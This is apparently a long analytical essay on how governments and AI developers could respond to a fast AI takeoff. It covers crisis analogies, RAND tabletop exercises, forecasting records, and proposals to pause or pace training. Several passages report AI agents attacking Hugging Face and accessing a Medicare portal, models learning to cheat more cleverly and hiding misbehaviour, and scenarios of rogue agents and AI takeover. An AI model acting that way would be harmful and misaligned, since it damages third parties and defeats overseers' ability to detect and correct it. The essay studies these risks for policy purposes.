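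The same reader thought AI would present fewer surprises, because the causes of misalignment should already be visible in weaker systems, where developers could fix them. Another reader objected that many of the pandemic's failures had involved familiar problems. For instance, regulators had delayed testing, and hospitals had put off reusing protective equipment even when a shortage was clearly coming. The first reader conceded this. The objection weakens the hope that institutions will manage as long as nothing surprises them.

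Others in the discussion thought a pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff than a slow one, since the virus was suddenly everywhere. Krakovna answered that she had first drafted the comparison for a takeoff lasting months, and that the response during 2020 fitted that case best. She considered readiness before 2020 the better guide to a slow takeoff. On her reading, the evidence from 2020 bears mainly on the kind of takeoff that Chan and colleagues describe.

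In a later comment, she added that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians didn't want to cancel Christmas. But governments generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones. Improving this way on AI would require surviving the earlier emergencies, having time between them, and facing a new danger that somewhat resembles the last.

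AI is also harder to handle than the pandemic because a careful developer can't close itself off from what a rival's system does. A careful country could keep out most of the virus by closing its borders, even if its neighbours were careless. On the other hand, a small number of companies and governments could decide not to build a dangerous AI system, whereas nobody could have decided against having a pandemic in 2020.

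### Six days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is a common example of a government that used its time well. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the president's advisers would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. The advisers learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. They could argue in private for six days about whether to bomb, invade or do something more limited, before the president announced a naval blockade on 22 October.

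At ten times the pace, six days would become about 14 hours, which is less than the deadline Kennedy feared. The comparison is only rough, because a government facing a takeoff would sometimes have weeks to decide and could prepare some options beforehand.

But Robert Kennedy is a doubtful witness. SuperSummary's study guide to *Thirteen Days* points out that he never specified what would have happened if the committee had had less time. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic picture of his part in the crisis to this memoir, published after his death. According to an article on the History News Network, when other advisers began to favour the blockade on 18 October, he asked scornfully whether a blockade had "ever brought anybody down". The next day he said it would be better for the advisers' children and grandchildren if the country faced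 the Soviet threat and eliminated it now.

In one respect his record makes the claim about time more credible. If a close adviser was still arguing for a confrontation on the fourth day, it is easy to imagine the president ordering an attack on the first. The record also suggests that two days may have brought most of the benefit, since the president and many of his advisers were already leaning towards a blockade by the 18th. If so, a government that could secure even 48 hours for a decision about AI would gain a good deal.

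A report from the United States Institute of Peace questions the usual lesson of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. It argues that the crisis shows how much lies beyond a president's control, and that efforts to manage a crisis work only erratically. But it also says that the outcome could have been very different under another president. Both could be true, since a leader's judgement can matter greatly without being enough to control events. A single crisis that ended well can't show how often similar crises would, and we can't test how this one would have ended with a different president or a shorter deadline.

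### Rehearsing a crisis

Exercises can be repeated, which is part of their appeal. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry act as a committee of the US National Security Council and advise the president on a crisis involving AI. Rich Girven, writing for the team, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and more than 1,400 hours of play. Each run lasts two hours, so the average group had about 13 players.

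*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in its series, covers six runs of a RAND exercise. In the scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks Washington for immediate support. Players repeatedly raised the need for a credible way to check such a claim and for the capacity to act quickly. They were right to worry about checking, because a president could start a needless race by accepting a false claim, or lose much of the time available to decide by dismissing a true one.

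*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. Players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI agent or somebody else. Many said that present capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. They therefore mostly prioritised preparation, such as making critical infrastructure more resilient and writing a detailed response plan.

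Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that governments in the exercises depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. The countries needed to cooperate, but their negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The report recommends international arrangements that can start quickly, and suggests that governments use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers.

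Another RAND scenario concerns biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes, among other measures, earlier warning of outbreaks, monitoring of how dangerous AI capabilities spread, and better intelligence and counterintelligence. Early detection is also one of the two parts of the preparedness index that Jang and colleagues linked to lower mortality in 2021. This agreement between a game and an analysis of national death records is slight, but the two methods are very different.

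Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018, lets participants explore how a race to build advanced AI might go. Its designers also wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. For *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), an expert in drawing out people's judgements questioned the game's three senior facilitators about what they had learned from running it. Facilitators watch many groups play, so they can notice repeated mistakes that a single player could not. But they also know what the game is meant to teach, and they may be more likely to remember the sessions that taught it well.

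### How much role-play can prove

Designers decide what happens in an exercise. If RAND writes a scenario in which nobody knows who launched an attack, players will naturally ask for better ways to find out. According to RAND's full report, each scenario depicts an acute crisis that also marks a step towards more advanced AI, so players never see a year without a crisis. They have two hours, they advise a fictional president, and they won't lose an election or a war if they choose badly.

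Exercises are better at revealing obstacles than at estimating how likely those obstacles are. If experienced people can't choose a response in an exercise because they lack a particular fact, lacking it would probably also hurt a real committee, which would be under more pressure. But a smooth exercise doesn't show that a real committee would cope, because the group may have happened to get an easy scenario or may have assumed that an order would be carried out.

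RAND's stated goal, "not prediction but preparedness", is modest and sensible, but with 52 runs the same platform could also test whether competence matters. Organisers could give half of the groups a response plan in advance and have experts judge the decisions without knowing which groups had the plan. They could also give some groups less time and see whether those groups chose riskier options, as Kennedy would have expected. These tests would only show effects on decisions in a game, but they would be better evidence than recurring themes from the discussions.

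### Response times in 2026

The problem of attribution posed in fictional scenarios arose in a real incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them.

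The victim had therefore made the attack public four days before the developer traced it to its own systems. If a national security committee had met on 17 July, it could have faced the same choice as RAND's players, with no way to know whether to call a company in San Francisco or warn a foreign government. The company responsible investigated itself and published the result, which a hostile state would have had no reason to do.

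OpenAI, rather than any government, decided how to contain the agents, and it later paused some of its training. Two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, did not publish their accounts until 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. That is quick for an investigation, and a rushed one might have got the facts wrong, but anyone who wanted an independent account before making new rules would have had to wait that long.

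The delay was far longer in Australia. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but the government was told only on 10 September. Unless it had noticed the access independently, the government could not have responded during those 84 days, however good its decision-making was.

The table shows how much AI progress would happen during each of these delays if progress were two or ten times as fast, measured by how long that progress would have taken at the earlier pace.

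| Delay | Actual length | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start of the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI tracing it | 9 days | 18 days | 3 months |
| From the end of the attack to the outside reports | 44 days | 3 months | 14 months |
| From the access to the Medicare portal to the government hearing of it | 84 days | 5.5 months | 2.3 years |

METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was about twice the earlier pace, so the middle column may already be roughly accurate for at least one developer. The right-hand column assumes that organisations would respond no faster than they did in 2026. That may be too pessimistic, because AI could help investigators search records, and companies that have been through one incident should handle the next one better. But AI can't shorten the time between a company learning something and telling anyone about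 it.

These are only two cases, and they are unlikely to be typical. An incident enters the record when somebody discovers and discloses it, so the cases with the longest delays are still missing. Response times calculated from known incidents will tend to be too short.

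## Do better forecasting and social science lead to better decisions?

A government that foresees an incident can start preparing before anyone reports it, which would avoid some of the delays of 2026. This helps only if the forecast is accurate, someone with authority uses it, and it changes their decision. The evidence is weaker for each successive condition. Good forecasters can predict many political and economic events months ahead, but they have repeatedly misjudged AI. Some AI companies and government agencies consult forecasters, but there is hardly any public evidence that this has changed a decision.

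### How forecasters keep score

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected such experts' forecasts for about two decades and found that on average they rarely beat simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. From 2011, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts, and the most accurate 2 per cent became known as superforecasters.

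The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by saying 90 per cent.

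Superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Eight more months of foresight would be very valuable in a takeoff lasting a year or two. But most of the study's questions were about familiar kinds of events, so forecasters could start from how often similar events had happened before.

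### Too slow and too fast on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, it asked them to predict the best score that any AI model would reach on a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent after the survey closed, which was almost five years ahead of the median expert's forecast.

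A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more by luck about one time in 20. So the forecast was probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

The panel's next forecasting error became apparent in less than three weeks. When a new survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' median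 forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. At the recent pace, two more doublings would pass eight hours in about half a year.

Superforecasters had done even worse in an earlier tournament on existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that they gave probabilities of only 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks. Experts in the field gave 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 9.3 per cent for something that then happens receives a penalty of 0.82, more than three times the penalty for guessing 50 per cent.

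Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests a reason for good forecasters' misses on AI. They usually start from historical frequencies and adjust them slightly, which may work worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the regular improvement of models as they get more computing power. Some experts the blogger spoke to doubted that the misses needed explaining. All AI capabilities tend to rise together, so several misses might really be one miss, and forecasters might do better from now on. Either way, skill at predicting elections is weak evidence that someone can predict a takeoff.

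Some predictions of AI progress have been too slow and others too fast, so moving every forecast earlier wouldn't fix the problem. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a 2023 analysis of forecasts on the Metaculus website, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications. The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario and found that events had moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. A minister who planned by *AI 2027* would therefore have acted early, while relying on the median expert would have meant acting too late on software tasks.

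Answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires people to put the machines to use, but 69 years is a long time for adoption. Even different wordings of the same definition moved answers by 10 to 15 years. These dates are therefore of little use to ministers without their definitions.

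### When a rough forecast is good enough

Accuracy matters most when different plausible forecasts would justify different actions. Suppose an inspection team costs $50 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if a dangerous system appeared within a year. The team is worth its cost if the chance of such a system appearing in that time is above 5 per cent. Two forecasters who put the chance at 10 and 60 per cent should therefore both support hiring the team, despite their large disagreement about AI.

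If the only effective measure were cancelling a $400 million training run, the threshold would be 40 per cent, and the two forecasters would give opposite advice. Institutions therefore don't have to wait for better forecasting to make cheap preparations, though they may need it for costly and disruptive decisions.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to organise scenarios, and warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. They want officials to follow several indicators in real time. Events in spring 2026 support this advice, since one new measurement showed nearly all the progress that had been forecast for the whole year. A trigger tied to the length of tasks AI can complete would have worked at any pace of progress, as long as somebody measured that length promptly, while a plan tied to a calendar date would have been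 mistimed because the forecasts were wrong.

### Does anybody act on the forecasts?

In 2026, someone who had spent about a year as the top forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, posted *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. He estimated that funders in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, but he couldn't find a forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision about something people care about.

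He contrasted this with malaria charities and AI policy campaigns, which could point to about 200,000 lives saved and to legislation, respectively. He thought forecasters had a tool and were looking for a problem to use it on. Most of the money had gone to websites and software, and very little to teams answering important questions. He also thought the fun of forecasting misled people, because someone who corrects the odds on a trivial question from 57 to 53 per cent can feel that they have improved the world's knowledge.

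Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the institute's influence was confidential. He wrote that it had informed AI companies' policies on increasingly capable models and advised senior American national security officials. His best public example was the tournament on existential risks, whose participants predicted that most existing AI benchmarks would soon become too easy. This helped persuade Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to offer grants for better benchmarks, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

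An organisation read some forecasts and spent money partly because of them, which is real evidence of use. But Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute's research, so it was an unusually willing audience. Outsiders can't check the confidential cases. Rosenberg conceded that the field's impact had fallen far short of his hopes and that typical forecasters' accuracy on AI capabilities had "underwhelmed" him. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks, whose effects are also spread out and hard to measure. That comparison is reasonable, although think tanks may not deserve all their funding either.

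Others in the same discussion reported mixed experiences. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, agreed that donors had put too much money into platforms and research, but said it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, knew of organisations interested in forecasts that together spend more than $100 billion a year, but she expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantive with forecasts. She knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, though she was working on one. Another commenter objected that even where a forecast had influenced a policy, nobody had shown that the influence was good.

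That last objection matters for AI because many of the forecasts were wrong in the same direction. A company that trusted the median expert in 2025 might have put off safeguards it turned out to need within months. The critic is therefore right to ask for evidence before donors pay for more forecasting websites. His case is weaker against work that starts from a decision somebody faces, but the field has only recently begun to do much of that work.

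Sarma and colleagues think officials underuse forecasts partly because the forecasts don't show how a choice would affect the outcome. If an adviser tells a minister that a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance, the minister still doesn't know whether a new inspection law would cut it to 10 per cent or leave it at 20. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate what would happen under different policies. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar approach in a small pilot. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, given various hypothetical results.

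### Choosing questions that matter

The most popular questions on forecasting websites are not necessarily the most useful. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for finding better ones. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, and asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which earlier events, each at least 10 per cent likely, would change that probability a lot. Because one event can make another more or less likely, the answers form a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

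The team turned the answers into 75 precisely defined questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how much their view of the final risk would change if it did or didn't happen. The team used these estimates to rank the questions by value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster can expect to learn from the answer.

In a simplified example, a forecaster puts the final risk at 10 per cent. A warning event has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and the forecaster would raise that estimate to 30 per cent if it happened and lower it to 5 per cent if it didn't. The average change in the estimate is 8 percentage points. If another event would raise the estimate to 60 per cent but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the average change would be about a tenth of a point. The first event is therefore far more worth watching for, even though the second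 would change the estimate more if it happened.

One of the highest-ranked questions in the study was whether AI systems would take away people's practical freedoms by 2030. The answer would be yes if, for example, AI systems in some country prevented at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limited internet access for more than 10 per cent of the population for at least three months. This question achieved 3.55 per cent of the highest possible value of information, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best of the popular questions taken from two forecasting websites. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

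The figure of nine is rough because it is based on eight people's quick guesses about very small probabilities. The method also took more than 20 interviews, though McCaslin and colleagues think shorter interviews or language models could reduce the work.

A larger problem for a fast takeoff is that the most informative events may come too late. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34 per cent, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffective response, which is the kind of disaster a warning should precede. Even the loss of internet access would count only after three months. A government could use the same method with a different final question, such as whether to approve the next training run, and keep only events it could observe before it had to decide.

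The interviews also showed that the superforecasters learned most from concrete harms, whereas the experts cared more about advanced capabilities and whether AI was aligned. The samples were tiny, and all the experts were already worried about AI while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. But if officials resemble the sceptics, a laboratory demonstration of misalignment might persuade the experts but not the officials.

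### AI forecasters

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The winner's developer told Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

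The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of 10 professional forecasters with a team of the 10 best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and too little to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that in a survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score there by 2028. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, so it stays fixed while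 the machines improve. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an obvious interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. Wilson's comparison doesn't have this problem, and it also shows machines catching up quickly.

People in the field also distrust claims based on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that information about the outcome can leak into the test, so a system may appear to predict an event it has in effect read about. The Metaculus competitions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made.

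None of these contests tests the kind of forecast a government would most want during a takeoff. The Metaculus Cup looks only about four months ahead, and its questions mostly concern familiar kinds of events. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of maths problems, that year. The blog counts this among the field's failures. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much either. Staff of the Forecasting Research Institute said that the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

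AI forecasters were also significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a good answer to a conditional question can mislead a minister who needs to know what a pause itself would do. Suppose a system correctly predicts that catastrophes are more likely in years when governments pause AI training. This could be because governments pause only after seeing signs of danger, in which case a pause might still reduce the risk.

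Because AI forecasts require few resources, a system could consider hundreds of combinations of circumstances and compare the forecasts for those that differ only in the policy. The institute is testing such methods in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. This is a clever way to check causal forecasts, but success might not carry over to an AI takeoff, because nothing in Freeciv resembles the arrival of a new kind of mind. For now, AI forecasters could be most useful for the ordinary questions that surround a takeoff, such as whether a rival state will sign an agreement or a factory will deliver chips on time. To use them as advisers, governments would also need procedures for checking their advice.

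### What social science could add

Forecasters estimate what will happen, while social scientists can sometimes explain why organisations make bad decisions even when staff have the right information. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. An AI developer that decides every three months whether to begin another round of training could make the same mistake, accepting a slightly worse safety result each time because the previous one led to no visible harm. Vaughan's research suggests that, before anybody sees the results, the developer should write down which result would stop the next round.

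Research on bargaining can help explain whether rivals could agree to slow down. The political scientist James Fearon argued that two states may fight even when both would prefer a deal. One reason is that each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Another is that a state which becomes much stronger may break its promise, which is also the obstacle to MacAskill and Moorhouse's early bargain between the United States and China. Negotiators could divide an agreement into small exchanges, such as one round of inspections for one delayed training run, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But if a single training run could give one side a decisive lead, even one such exchange would be too risky.

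Barry Staw and colleagues argued in 1981 that organisations under threat tend to rely on fewer sources of information, concentrate authority at the top and fall back on familiar responses. This can work when the threat is familiar, but in a takeoff it probably wouldn't be. A president's advisers might therefore need a standing duty to hear from outside technical experts during the weeks when they would least want to.

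These studies suggest mechanisms to look for, but we can't tell from them how common each would be in a takeoff, because no government has dealt with a technology that speeds up its own development. Researchers also study disasters more than the many problems that people noticed and quietly fixed, so the famous cases may exaggerate how often organisations fail. Theories of bargaining assume that each side can at least guess at the other's interests, which may not be true of a misaligned AI system. Theories of organisations are about people, who get tired, fear for their careers and talk to journalists, while AI agents might do none of these things.

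Sarma and colleagues want to bring cognitive scientists, historians of technology and econometricians (economists who specialise in statistical evidence) into a field that relies on a narrow set of methods. These researchers may be most useful for collecting better evidence before a takeoff. AI developers already make the relevant kinds of decisions regularly. Before each major training run or release, a company could record what its leaders expect, which evidence would change their minds and what they decide, then compare this with the result. It could also give the forecasts to randomly chosen review teams and see whether their decisions differ from those of the other teams. A few dozen decisions would be a small sample, but they would be about AI and made by the people who would have to make such decisions in a takeoff.

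## Can delaying training runs improve the outcome?

Frontier developers can choose to delay large training runs. A delay improves the outcome only if safety work, security or an agreement between rivals catches up with the danger in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, mostly for weeks at a time, and Anthropic found and fixed thousands of security flaws during one delay. Nobody has shown that any of these pauses made an AI takeover less likely.

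Suppose that in 12 months a developer will have a model that can hide its misbehaviour, but a method for detecting this will take 18 months. Delaying the model by six months closes the gap, provided the researchers keep working at the same speed. But if they need the new model to develop the method, both will arrive later and the gap will remain. The delay also does little good if a rival trains a similar model in 12 months.

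Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks earlier calls for a pause were pointless because there were no suitable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying alignment on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Current models can do both, so he believes that even an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

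People use the word "pause" for different measures. A company can delay one training run while it keeps running experiments and improving its existing models. Companies or governments can limit how fast capabilities grow, which is what "pacing" usually means. Or everyone can stop training more capable models, as Yudkowsky and MIRI's governance team want.

A developer can also do more safety work without delaying a run. Anthropic recently devoted about 6 per cent of its research computing power to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. Raising that share to 12 per cent for a year would give safety research as much computing power as two years at the old share. Safety research needs more than computing power, and some of it takes time regardless of the resources it gets. But a company that delays a run without moving any of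 the other 94 per cent of its research computing power to safety is using the time badly.

### Proposals for slowing down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling on governments to pace the development of the most capable AI. Amodei took up the phrase in September and gave two reasons: AI's growing ability to build its successors had greatly sped up progress since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

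His plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first step, and OpenAI soon promised to match it.

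*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written partly in response to the employees' letter, proposes a more conditional approach. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the think tank Institute for Progress, want the US government to define thresholds at which automated AI research would probably pose severe risks. A developer that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would do little harm if the danger never appeared and would not put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

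Greenblatt's Plan A has the longest slowdown of these proposals, at ten years. He also helped write the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). The slowdown requires rival powers to agree to it and to be able to check that the others have slowed down.

Christiano would probably slow down immediately. In the introduction to his lectures, Christiano and Wiblin explain that the purpose of slowing now is to build the security, governance and risk management people would need to slow down later, when it matters most. A company that discovers its model is dangerous can't safely stop work on it if thieves can copy it or a rival will carry on. Christiano also points out that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so a company could mistake a more dangerous model for a safer one. On this argument, an early slowdown can be worthwhile even if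 current models are fairly harmless.

### A speed limit measured in days

The most precise proposal came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models improve the next generation of models. After a significantly more capable model was developed, there would be a waiting period before anyone could use it to improve future models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety research.

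The effect depends on how long each generation takes. If a developer needs 90 days to produce a new model, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 16 per cent, while a 90-day wait doubles it. If AI has shortened the cycle to 30 days, the 14-day wait lengthens it by nearly half and the 90-day wait makes it four times as long. Even if AI reduced development time to almost nothing, a developer could produce at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

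The rule would therefore set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, an important factor in his analysis of takeoff speed. The rule's weakness is that older models can continue the research while the new one waits. A developer could also release a series of small improvements, none of which counts as a significant advance, so the agency would need to measure the total improvement over several months as well as the difference between successive models.

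In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait per model generation absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations would bring AI beyond human control, in which case six such waits would postpone the disaster by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to abandon the project and says that Amodei should not make a longer wait depend on his competitors. His calculation is fair if nobody learns anything during those 84 days. If evaluators found a dangerous fault during one of the waits and the company stopped, the wait would have achieved far more than a 14-day delay. Two weeks is a short time to find such a fault, though, especially in a model that hides it.

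### Bostrom's calculation

Waiting also has downsides, since superintelligence might cure diseases and slow ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people already alive and asks which launch date would maximize their life expectancy, with or without adjusting for quality of life.

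In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, their risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on assuming very long lives and a choice between launching immediately and never launching.

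Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let P be the risk of catastrophe from launching now, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Under his assumptions, a further short wait is worthwhile as long as P is falling by more than this amount per year:

m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant m₀ of 2.5 per cent, and one of 1,400 years to an m₁ of about 0.07 per cent. With a 20 per cent risk, waiting is therefore worthwhile if safety research is cutting the risk by more than 1.9 percentage points a year. The table shows how long people should wait if the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. For example, a 10 per cent fall reduces a 50 per cent risk to 45 per cent.

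| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits mostly make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very slow research often makes waiting pointless and very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. So if two people agree that the present risk is 50 per cent but disagree about how much safety research achieves, one could reasonably recommend launching now and the other waiting nine years.

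The model's constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, and again with a risk of 20 per cent, waiting would be worthwhile if the risk were falling by about half a percentage point a year.

About 7 million people die every six weeks. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them from the day it arrived, a six-week delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by 0.09 percentage points. The delay would probably lead to fewer than 7 million deaths, because new treatments would still need trials and factories. But this argument only supports delays that reduce the risk, and a company that learned nothing in those six weeks would only postpone treatment for patients.

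### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's results depend heavily on leaving out future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that this assumption almost determines the answer, and that most living people care about humanity's future. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this perspective all things considered, and that philosophers often examine one part of a complicated moral view at a time. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but governments should not treat its optimal dates as policy advice.

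If only the survival of the species mattered, the waits would be much longer. Bostrom summarises an earlier model by Binder that weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of other catastrophes. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait on Binder's approach is about 29 years, compared with eight months in the table.

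Another commenter objected that the comparison leaves out futures worse than death, such as one in which a few powerful people control an obedient superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude. Time spent on alignment would not prevent this unless people also used that time to limit who could control the system. Others asked why medical research couldn't extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would make longer delays sensible, because fewer people would die while waiting.

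### Pausing early or late

Bostrom often favours moving quickly until a system capable of AGI exists, then pausing for months or a few years before its full release. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after such a system appears, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. Progress would remain fairly quick for perhaps another year, until the easier problems had been solved. In some of his scenarios, it is worth reaching AGI sooner to begin this work.

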